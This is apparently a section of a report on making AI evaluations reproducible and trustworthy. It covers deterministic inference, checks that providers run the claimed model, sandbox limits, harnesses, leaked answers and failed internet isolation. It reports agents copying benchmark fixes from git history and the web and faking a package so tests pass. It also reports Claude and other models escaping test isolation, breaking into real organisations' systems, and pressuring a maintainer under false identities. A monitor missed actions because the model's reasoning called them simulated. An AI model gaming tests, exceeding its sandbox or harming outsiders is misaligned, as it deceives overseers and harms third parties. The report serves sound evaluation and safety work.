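The content of the other requests in a batch seems to matter less than their number. In Cankaya's tests, changing the text of the other requests never altered the output for the first one. However, *DiFR* points out a possible exception for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If those parts have limited capacity, one customer's tokens can affect where another's go.

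### How much scores and answer lengths change

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these differences matter for benchmark results. They ran four models, two of them reasoning models, on five mathematics and coding benchmarks at temperature 0. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They ran all 12 in BF16, FP16 (another 16-bit format, with ten bits for the digits) and FP32. The table gives the standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems.

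| Model | Accuracy, in points: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 | Answer length, in tokens: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three answers, because the test has only 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. The gap in answer length between the reasoning models and the others arises partly because the set-up allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

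Individual answers were much less stable than the scores. With the first model in the table, more than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. This may barely affect the score on a large benchmark, but an evaluator who wants to re-examine a particular answer will often fail to reproduce it.

Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. It makes near-ties much less likely to flip but doesn't keep the order of the sums constant, so it can't guarantee identical output as batch-invariant kernels can.

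They advise evaluators to use FP32 for a single greedy run, or to sample several times at a higher temperature and report the average with error bars. They also found that scores from sampled runs varied between configurations, and attributed this largely to numerical precision. I'd be cautious about that explanation for AIME'24. With 16 attempts per problem, the standard deviation was under 2 points, and chance in sampling could produce about as much variation in 480 attempts.

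The two studies measured different things, so their findings on batch size only seem to disagree. Fu and colleagues kept to one GPU, changed the other requests in the batch, and found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared results across different numbers of GPUs and found more variation in smaller batches. An evaluator can't determine a safe batch size from either result.

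### Deterministic modes in serving software

Open-source servers adopted batch-invariant kernels quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode for the SGLang server later in September 2025. In sets of 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs for the same request, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode's average slowdown was 34% with the two faster attention kernels. LMSYS compares this with the 62% slowdown from Thinking Machines Lab, but the two tests used different workloads. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

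SGLang's mode also works above temperature 0, because users can send a seed with each request.

An older version of vLLM's documentation said that its online server did not support reproducibility, because scheduling requests in a fixed order was almost impossible. The current page, *Reproducibility*, instead tells users to turn on batch invariance, which makes the scheduling order irrelevant. It guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and vLLM version. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta, although the developers have verified it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When a model is split across several GPUs, the order of addition can still depend on the batch if the GPUs exchange data of an unusual size.

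Turning on the mode does not always work. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that none of the several small models tested with vLLM's first implementation was batch-invariant on their machines. The tests did not include the model for which the developers had claimed success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, written by the engineer monishver11 in 2026, describes one of vLLM's own tests failing intermittently on one type of GPU with the mode on, while it passed on others. An evaluator should therefore send one prompt many times under varying load before relying on the mode. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes ready-made commands for this.

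Other designs try to reduce the overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, checks them deterministically with the same model, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ, so the user receives only checked tokens. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and, Cankaya reports, claims they add minimal overhead. That would make it practical to offer determinism to ordinary customers, but an outside tester still depends on the provider to turn it on.

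### Checking a computation that someone else ran

Repeatability also lets a third party check whether a provider used the model and settings it claims. The verifier needs the weights, the prompt, the tokens the provider returned and the seed. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can do this check.

*DiFR* describes a check that tolerates small numerical differences. Most servers choose a token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the largest total:

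chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Sampling this way gives each token the same probability as the softmax formula does. The seed determines the noise, so the provider and verifier have identical noise and can disagree only if their logits or settings differ.

In the login example, the logits are 2 for "edit", 1 for "test" and 0 for "search", at temperature 1. If the shared seed gives noise of −0.20, 0.79 and 0.10, the totals are 1.80, 1.79 and 0.10, so the verifier expects "edit". If the provider returned "test", the gap is only 0.01 and rounding could explain it. If the provider returned "search", the gap is 1.70, and a wrong model, temperature or seed is much more likely. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for machines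 known to use the correct model, temperature and seed.

The verifier feeds the whole prompt and answer into the model at once and gets the logits for every position. This is often three to five times faster than generating the text again.

In *DiFR*'s tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines running the model as claimed. The check detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and verifier used different types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on one of the three models. Other ways of combining the gaps did better.

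Sharing the seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can only check whether the returned tokens are, on average, about as probable as they should be. A provider serving a quantised model could adjust the temperature until that average looks right. In *DiFR*'s experiment, this got past the check on averages but not the check that used a shared seed. For models with published weights, testers can already use the method at temperature 0, where sampling isn't random and no seed is needed.

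Someone still has to decide which numerical differences are acceptable. One honest implementation of Qwen3-30B differed from the reference by about as much as the 8-bit memory did, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

Cankaya's approach is to reproduce the computation exactly. The provider records its hardware, software and number format once, and logs the batch size as a single integer at every step. A verifier can then require the results to match bit for bit. Cankaya also built a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and validated it on a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. The rounding errors in each section of the computation then become evidence of which hardware and software the provider used. Logging the batch size would let evaluators treat one major source of hidden randomness as an ordinary test condition.

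*EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper about its own service, also relies on exact repetition, with independent parties rerunning a disputed request and comparing the outputs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead describes an audit for providers who won't reveal their weights. The auditor sends requests like any other customer and asks for proof only after receiving the answers. The provider then has to prove how far its answers are from what the claimed model would compute, and the auditor looks for a systematic deviation over many requests. The provider can't use the genuine model only for audited requests, because it doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will pick.

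### The objection that determinism hides behaviour

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and an evaluator who sees one answer per prompt learns little about that distribution. A model may appear reliable on a standard prompt but fail on a paraphrase, or give a harmful answer only once in many samples. The paper also warns that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards once will do so every time.

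The paper recommends distributional reproducibility, meaning that the frequencies of different answers stay stable across seeds, hardware and batches. For many uses it would accept semantic stability, where the wording varies but the meaning or outcome stays the same.

The objection is convincing against greedy decoding with one run per prompt, but much weaker against batch-invariant kernels, which remove only the variation due to rounding and leave deliberate sampling intact. Suppose a model deletes a failing test in 2% of runs at temperature 1. A greedy run would probably never show this. With 200 different seeds, the evaluator would expect about four cases and have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If the server is deterministic and the evaluator has saved the seeds, they can replay those runs exactly and look for the cause.

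*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that bit-for-bit determinism is very useful for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. But estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires many seeds. SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the user sends another, so if an evaluator turns on deterministic mode and forgets to change the seed, the behaviour will seem to occur either always or never.

### What to fix when replaying an agent's run

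An agent's run depends on the sandbox as well as the model, so a deterministic server is only part of what a replay needs. To generate the same run again, an evaluator has to fix or save:

- the exact weights, with a checksum of the files, and the number format;
- the GPU model, the number of GPUs and how the server divides the model among them;
- the versions of the serving software, its libraries and its kernels;
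- the batch size at every step, unless the server is in a tested batch-invariant mode;
- the temperature, top-p and other sampling settings, the output limit, and the seed of each request;
- the full prompt as the model received it, including tool descriptions, hidden instructions and any inserted date;
- the harness version, with its rules for shortening the context, retrying failed calls and ordering the results of simultaneous ones;
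- the container image, with its files, packages, permissions and environment variables, and the seeds of any programs that draw random numbers;
- the clock and time zone in the sandbox, and any time limits on commands;
- every tool output, including web pages, error messages and timeouts;
- the grader, with its own model, settings and seeds if it uses one.

Elapsed time is an easily overlooked source of variation between runs. Many test programs print how long they took, so the agent might read "14 passed in 0.43s" in the original run and "14 passed in 0.47s" in the replay. That line becomes part of the model's prompt, so even a deterministic server may choose a different next token. Fixing the date doesn't help, because elapsed time depends on how busy the machine is. The harness has to return the saved output instead of running the command again.

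The harness can replay saved outputs only while the agent issues the same commands in the same order. If the agent issues a different command, the harness has no saved output to return, and it should stop and report the step where the runs diverged. If it ran the command live and continued, it would produce a new run that looks like a replay.

On a commercial endpoint, evaluators can't fix the first four items, so they usually can't make the model generate the same run again. They can still rerun the agent's commands from the transcript in a fresh copy of the sandbox. If an output differs from the saved one, the sandbox has changed or contains some randomness of its own, and evaluators can fix either problem without the provider's help.

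## Measuring the effect of computing resources, tools and leaked answers

An agent works inside the sandbox throughout a run, so its score can depend on how much memory the sandbox has, what the harness lets the agent remember, and whether the agent can find a copy of the answer. An evaluator can measure each effect by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only that condition. Several teams did this in 2026, and some of the effects were larger than the gaps between top models on public leaderboards.

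### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

The software that runs containers takes two memory settings. It reserves the guaranteed allocation before the run starts, and it shuts the container down if memory use reaches the kill limit. Between the two, a container can use the machine's spare memory.

Suppose the specification for the login task recommends 2 GB of memory. The agent's tests usually use 1.8 GB, but briefly use 2.1 GB when two of them overlap. If the evaluator has set both the guarantee and the limit to 2 GB, the system kills the container at that moment and the run counts as a failure, even if the repair was correct. With a guarantee of 2 GB and a limit of 6 GB, the run would continue.

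Anthropic had this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic had guaranteed each container the task's recommended resources and allowed it no more, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

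Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The specification (1x) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification (3x) | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
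| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The fall in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but it barely improved the score. Most of the runs that crashed under strict enforcement were not on track to reach a correct solution anyway. The change in score was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), though the data are still consistent with a gain of about 2 points.

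Above 3x the pattern reversed, with errors falling by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer hit an error had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents that could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

Generous resource limits reduce noise, but they also change what the benchmark measures. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library, which works under either limit. Tight limits favor methods that use few resources, and loosening them helps brute-force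 approaches. Testing under either limit is reasonable, but readers need to know which one the score reflects.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Other Claude models' scores on Terminal-Bench changed in the same direction, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

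In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud business AWS ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times per model, with the official memory and time limits and without them. Without the limits, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.9% to 83.1% and GPT-5.2 from 62.7% to 74.6%, but Claude Sonnet 4.0 gained less than a point. Most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that kept running out of time. GPT-5.2-codex was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.2 with the limits and about 1 point behind without them, but each score had a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the change in order may be chance. The team removed both limits together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

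Time limits also make the score depend on the speed of the surrounding systems, because installing packages, waiting for a slow model server and retrying failed requests all use up time the agent could have spent on the task. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but did not measure this formally.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed resources and the kill limit separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guarantee achieved this. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match.

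The grader can also run out of memory. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to a coding benchmark maintained by Scale AI, one of the two companies involved. For projects written in Go, the grader had been running every test when it needed only a few. Restricting it to the relevant packages on 253 tasks removed out-of-memory failures and timeouts. Giving more memory only to the agent would not have fixed these failures.

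### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses in September 2026.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model decides what to write in its notes, and the harness carries those notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

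| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two most quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results on each harness, but they come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort. Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points on the Standard harness and almost nothing on the Provider Adapter.

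OpenAI had offered an explanation in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, the score rose to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and in selling the service that includes these features, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so readers can't tell how much each one contributed.

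ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A low score on an unfamiliar harness is weak evidence for a safety evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability. A drawback of the Provider Adapter is that ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves, so the transcript lacks some of the information the model was using.

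Missing harness labels caused confusion straight away. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on a different harness, the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement, but a good part of the reported jump came from the change of harness.

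Harness effects are often much smaller. Dan and colleagues ran three models with published weights in three coding harnesses on 642 tasks. Scores in each model's best and worst harness differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. In an older comparison on a different coding benchmark, Epoch AI reported differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators should therefore check the effect for each model, since a choice of harness that matters little for one may matter more for another.

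### Answers within the agent's reach

SWE-Bench Pro takes its 731 public tasks from changes that programmers made to real open-source projects. The agent receives the project as it was before the change, and hidden tests check its work. The correct code is on the public web. In the original containers, it was often also in the git history, the project's record of changes, because that record still included changes made after the task's starting point.

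Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how often agents exploited this. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5, so it competes with the developers of some of the models it tested. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without being shown which ones had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. Across all runs, the model found the fix on the web in 57% and in the git history in 9%.

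Cursor then deleted the history before each run, restored it for grading, and blocked internet access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

These figures also show that a model may copy an answer it could have worked out. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1). If the model could solve none of those tasks without the fix, its score would have dropped by about 55 points, to about 32%. It dropped by only 14 points, which suggests that the model could solve roughly three quarters of them unaided. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%).

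The original score therefore overstated the model's coding ability by less than the 63% suggests. It was much less reliable as evidence of how the model had reached its answers, which matters if the evaluator is studying behaviour. Whether copying counts as cheating depends on the instructions. A programmer at work would be expected to search the web, and Jain notes that some evaluations test how well agents use what they find.

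Cursor's commercial interest doesn't seem to explain the result, since its own model, Composer 2.5, fell further than Opus 4.8, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain mentions two limitations. Cursor's copies of the SWE-bench containers predated a fix that removed future git history, and the size of the gap depended on the prompt. Agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Blocking the web may also have deprived the agents of legitimate help, such as documentation, so some of the 14 points may not come from copied fixes.

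Other organisations have confirmed the basic problem:

- Gupta and colleagues kept the internet off throughout and removed only the future git history. Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4 from 59.9% to 56.6%, while many other models barely changed.
- The AI company Poolside became suspicious when a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend but did not improve on other benchmarks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to git history. The company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used leaked answers through git history or web search.
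- NIST, the US standards institute, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found agents looking up answers on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. There were only three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3.

The studies disagree about how much particular models benefit. Jain found a drop of less than 1 point for Opus 4.6, while Gupta and colleagues found a drop of almost 7. Datacurve, which promotes a rival benchmark, found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 read the fix from the history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

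Prompts probably account for some of the disagreement. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to read a file's git history before editing it, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without the instruction and with future commits removed, it scored 49.7%. They did not test the instruction with future commits removed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from legitimate use of older changes.

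The sandbox can also give an agent a reason to look for the answer. In one of Jain's examples, the task was to fix a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the container included a later version in which the bug no longer occurred. When the agent failed to reproduce the bug, it inferred that somebody had already fixed it and started searching for the fix.

Agents can still take shortcuts when the web is blocked. Dan and colleagues found that some agents, unable to download a software package, made a fake version of it inside the sandbox. The tests passed there but failed when the researchers applied the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the container, because those changes did not include the fake package. Grading in a fresh container catches this kind of forgery, but someone still has to check the submitted code itself for fakes.

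### Testing one condition at a time

To measure the effect of one condition, the evaluator needs two sets of runs that differ only in that condition. The runs should use the same tasks and alternate between the two set-ups, so that a slowdown on the model's server affects both equally. Cursor changed git history and internet access together, so its comparison shows that the original score was unreliable but not which leak mattered more. Gupta and colleagues' test isolates the effect of the git history.

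When a model can reach the same answers by two routes, the measured effect of each route depends on whether the evaluator starts with both open or both closed. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks in a sealed sandbox and 75% when it can reach the answers through the git history, the web or both. If the evaluator starts with both routes open and closes only one, the score won't change, because the model can use the other. After testing each route this way, they might conclude that neither matters. If they start with both closed and open only one, the score will rise by 15 points, whichever one they open.

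Counting the tasks that changed result in each direction also helps. Dan and colleagues describe a parallel project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures when leaks were blocked, and 15 of its failures became passes. The 15 give a rough idea of how many results change by chance. If the overall score changes only slightly, evaluators need repeated runs and a standard error.

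The next step is to find out why runs failed. The container may have run out of memory, a download may have timed out, the grader may have crashed, or the model may have written bad code. In Epoch AI's comparison of model providers, some endpoints refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch AI deliberately scored these errors as failures to show how much a provider can affect a result, but an evaluator who did the same by accident would underestimate the model.

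Dropping every crashed run creates the opposite problem. Anthropic's experiment suggests that runs which exhaust their memory would have been less likely than others to succeed anyway, so leaving them out would inflate the model's score. It is usually better to fix the fault and repeat the affected runs, under a rule chosen in advance. In their harness comparison, Dan and colleagues allowed one repeat, with fewer simultaneous runs, for any run that had reached the time limit or crashed without passing. This gave slow agents a second chance, but the rule was the same for every model and harness.

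Successful runs need reading too, since a copied answer gets the same score as an original one. Evaluators can't closely read thousands of long transcripts, so they use language models to pick out suspicious ones. NIST describes how CAISI gives several reviewer models the transcript, the score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that something is wrong on a scale from 1 to 10, and CAISI's published results count cases with an average rating of at least 5. A person should check samples of both the flagged and unflagged runs, because the reviewer models flag some runs wrongly and miss some real problems. NIST also recommends publishing transcripts so that outsiders can look for cheating and confirm that the conditions were consistent.

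### Broken and excluded tasks

Some benchmark tasks have tests that reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and software engineers identified 249. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others checked too little of the requested feature. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

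Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new set. Gupta and colleagues had measured 79.5% for the same model on the original 731 tasks, with a different harness and the leaky containers. The repairs probably account for most of the 20-point difference, so a reader who didn't know the scores came from different versions of the benchmark might think the model had improved.

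Choosing which tasks to repair can favour some models. One of Dan and colleagues' audits looked for faulty tasks among the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was more likely to find faults that had hurt those two models. The researchers limited this risk by also comparing every task's instructions with its tests, and by having engineers review each flag. When they rewrote a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone.

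Evaluators also leave tasks out for practical reasons. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the benchmark, enough to change the order of two closely matched models. Gupta and colleagues instead kept every task in the total and counted infrastructure failures against the model. Three SWE-Bench Pro tasks always failed on their servers, which lowered the highest possible score by 0.41 points.

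Evaluators should list each excluded task by name in the report, give the reason for excluding it, and say whether they decided before or after seeing the results. Readers can then recompute another model's score on the same tasks.

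## Checking whether the sandbox is cut off from the internet

Cursor blocked the web to stop agents copying fixes, and its comparison was valid only if the block held. Evaluators often write in a report, or tell the model in the prompt, that a sandbox has no internet access. In 2026 several learned, sometimes months after the runs, that this was false. Such a mistake changes what a score measures and can also expose outsiders to a model running without its usual safeguards.

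### Open access that nobody had noticed

Irregular is a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for several AI developers. Its tests of Claude were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into machines on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the public versions, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

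Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Some test machines did have access, and neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In the one with the most serious impact, Claude accessed a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

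Anthropic describes the cause both as a misunderstanding between the companies and as a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. A written agreement can clear up a misunderstanding, but prevention also requires testing the network, since only a test will reveal a misconfiguration.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. This led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It stopped all of them that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have been online. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

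Anthropic had been checking some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, and sampling is a poor way to find something that rare. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

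### What each search could miss

Anthropic searched its transcripts three times.

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 23 July | 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents in six runs |
| August | A set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run from January |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million, of which 9.2 million went to a second stage | The same four incidents and no others as severe |

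In July, Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and used an AI agent to search the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR. They contained one incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and moved the earliest known case back from April to January.

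The July search covered only runs in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, even though Anthropic had just learned that its beliefs about internet access were unreliable. Reading those transcripts more carefully could not have revealed problems in the runs left out. An evaluator in this position also has to search the runs that were supposedly cut off from the internet.

The last search covered every transcript from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, other logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and sent 1.9% of the transcripts to the next stage. Such a filter can only detect what the transcript contains, so it can miss internet access if an agent starts a program that contacts an outside machine and prints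 nothing about it, or if the harness shortens a long output before saving it.

In the second stage, Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter had picked out. When Anthropic tried one of its regular monitors on the incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The same kind of reasoning could have misled Claude in the large search.

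The large search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, and a method that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The result also doesn't show how many milder cases there were.

For anyone using the scores, the number of incidents matters less than the number of runs with open internet access, which neither Anthropic's July account nor Irregular's gives. If a model looked up a solution online and harmed nobody, that would not count as an incident, but its score would no longer describe an offline test. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations in August, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. Faulty conditions are probably much more common than the incidents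 that draw attention to them.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings. METR has also looked for similar problems in its own evaluations, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

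### Irregular's account and the other disclosures

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, in which the model plays a malicious employee who wants data from a company's database. The engineers invented a name for the company and, as usual, checked that it did not belong to a real one, but they missed a little-known website whose domain matched the name. The model's instructions included both the name and the internal addresses where it should look for the target. In most runs the model stayed at those addresses, but in a handful it went after the real domain.

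Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Automatic tools struggle to pick out the incidents because a model doing its assigned task in a cybersecurity test looks like an attacker throughout, and most existing monitors flag that legitimate activity too.

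The rate is hard to interpret because Irregular does not give the total number of simulations. If Anthropic's seven runs all counted as advanced simulations, the total must be more than 70,000, and other customers' incidents would push it higher. Irregular also does not explain which simulations it counted. Suppose there were ten incidents in 100,000 simulations, but only 1,000 of those simulations had both open internet access and a target that the model could not reach. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves when a test goes wrong needs the rate under those conditions, which would be 1 in 100.

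The companies also differ on how far the problem extended. Irregular says it originated in a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular may be referring only to the matching company name. A customer can discard the results and keep the rest if the fault lay in one scenario, but if several scenarios shared a faulty network set-up, they have to recheck all of them.

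Other developers had used the same tests. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet after being told they had no access. OpenAI (2026) reports that a model exploited a weakness in the real website with the matching name, and that Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models were also involved. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by a security company executive, adds a case with Google's Gemini, bringing the number of developers with disclosures to four.

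Irregular has promised a white paper on running cybersecurity tests safely, but does not seem to have published it yet.

### Deliberate access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month under very different conditions. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks.

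In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI knew that its sandbox was online, so it can specify that its finding applies to runs with internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs with open access and no filters, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are far above Irregular's 1 in 10,000, but the two sets of tests used different tasks, and every AISI run had internet access. The rates therefore don't show that AISI's set-up made the behaviour hundreds of times more likely.

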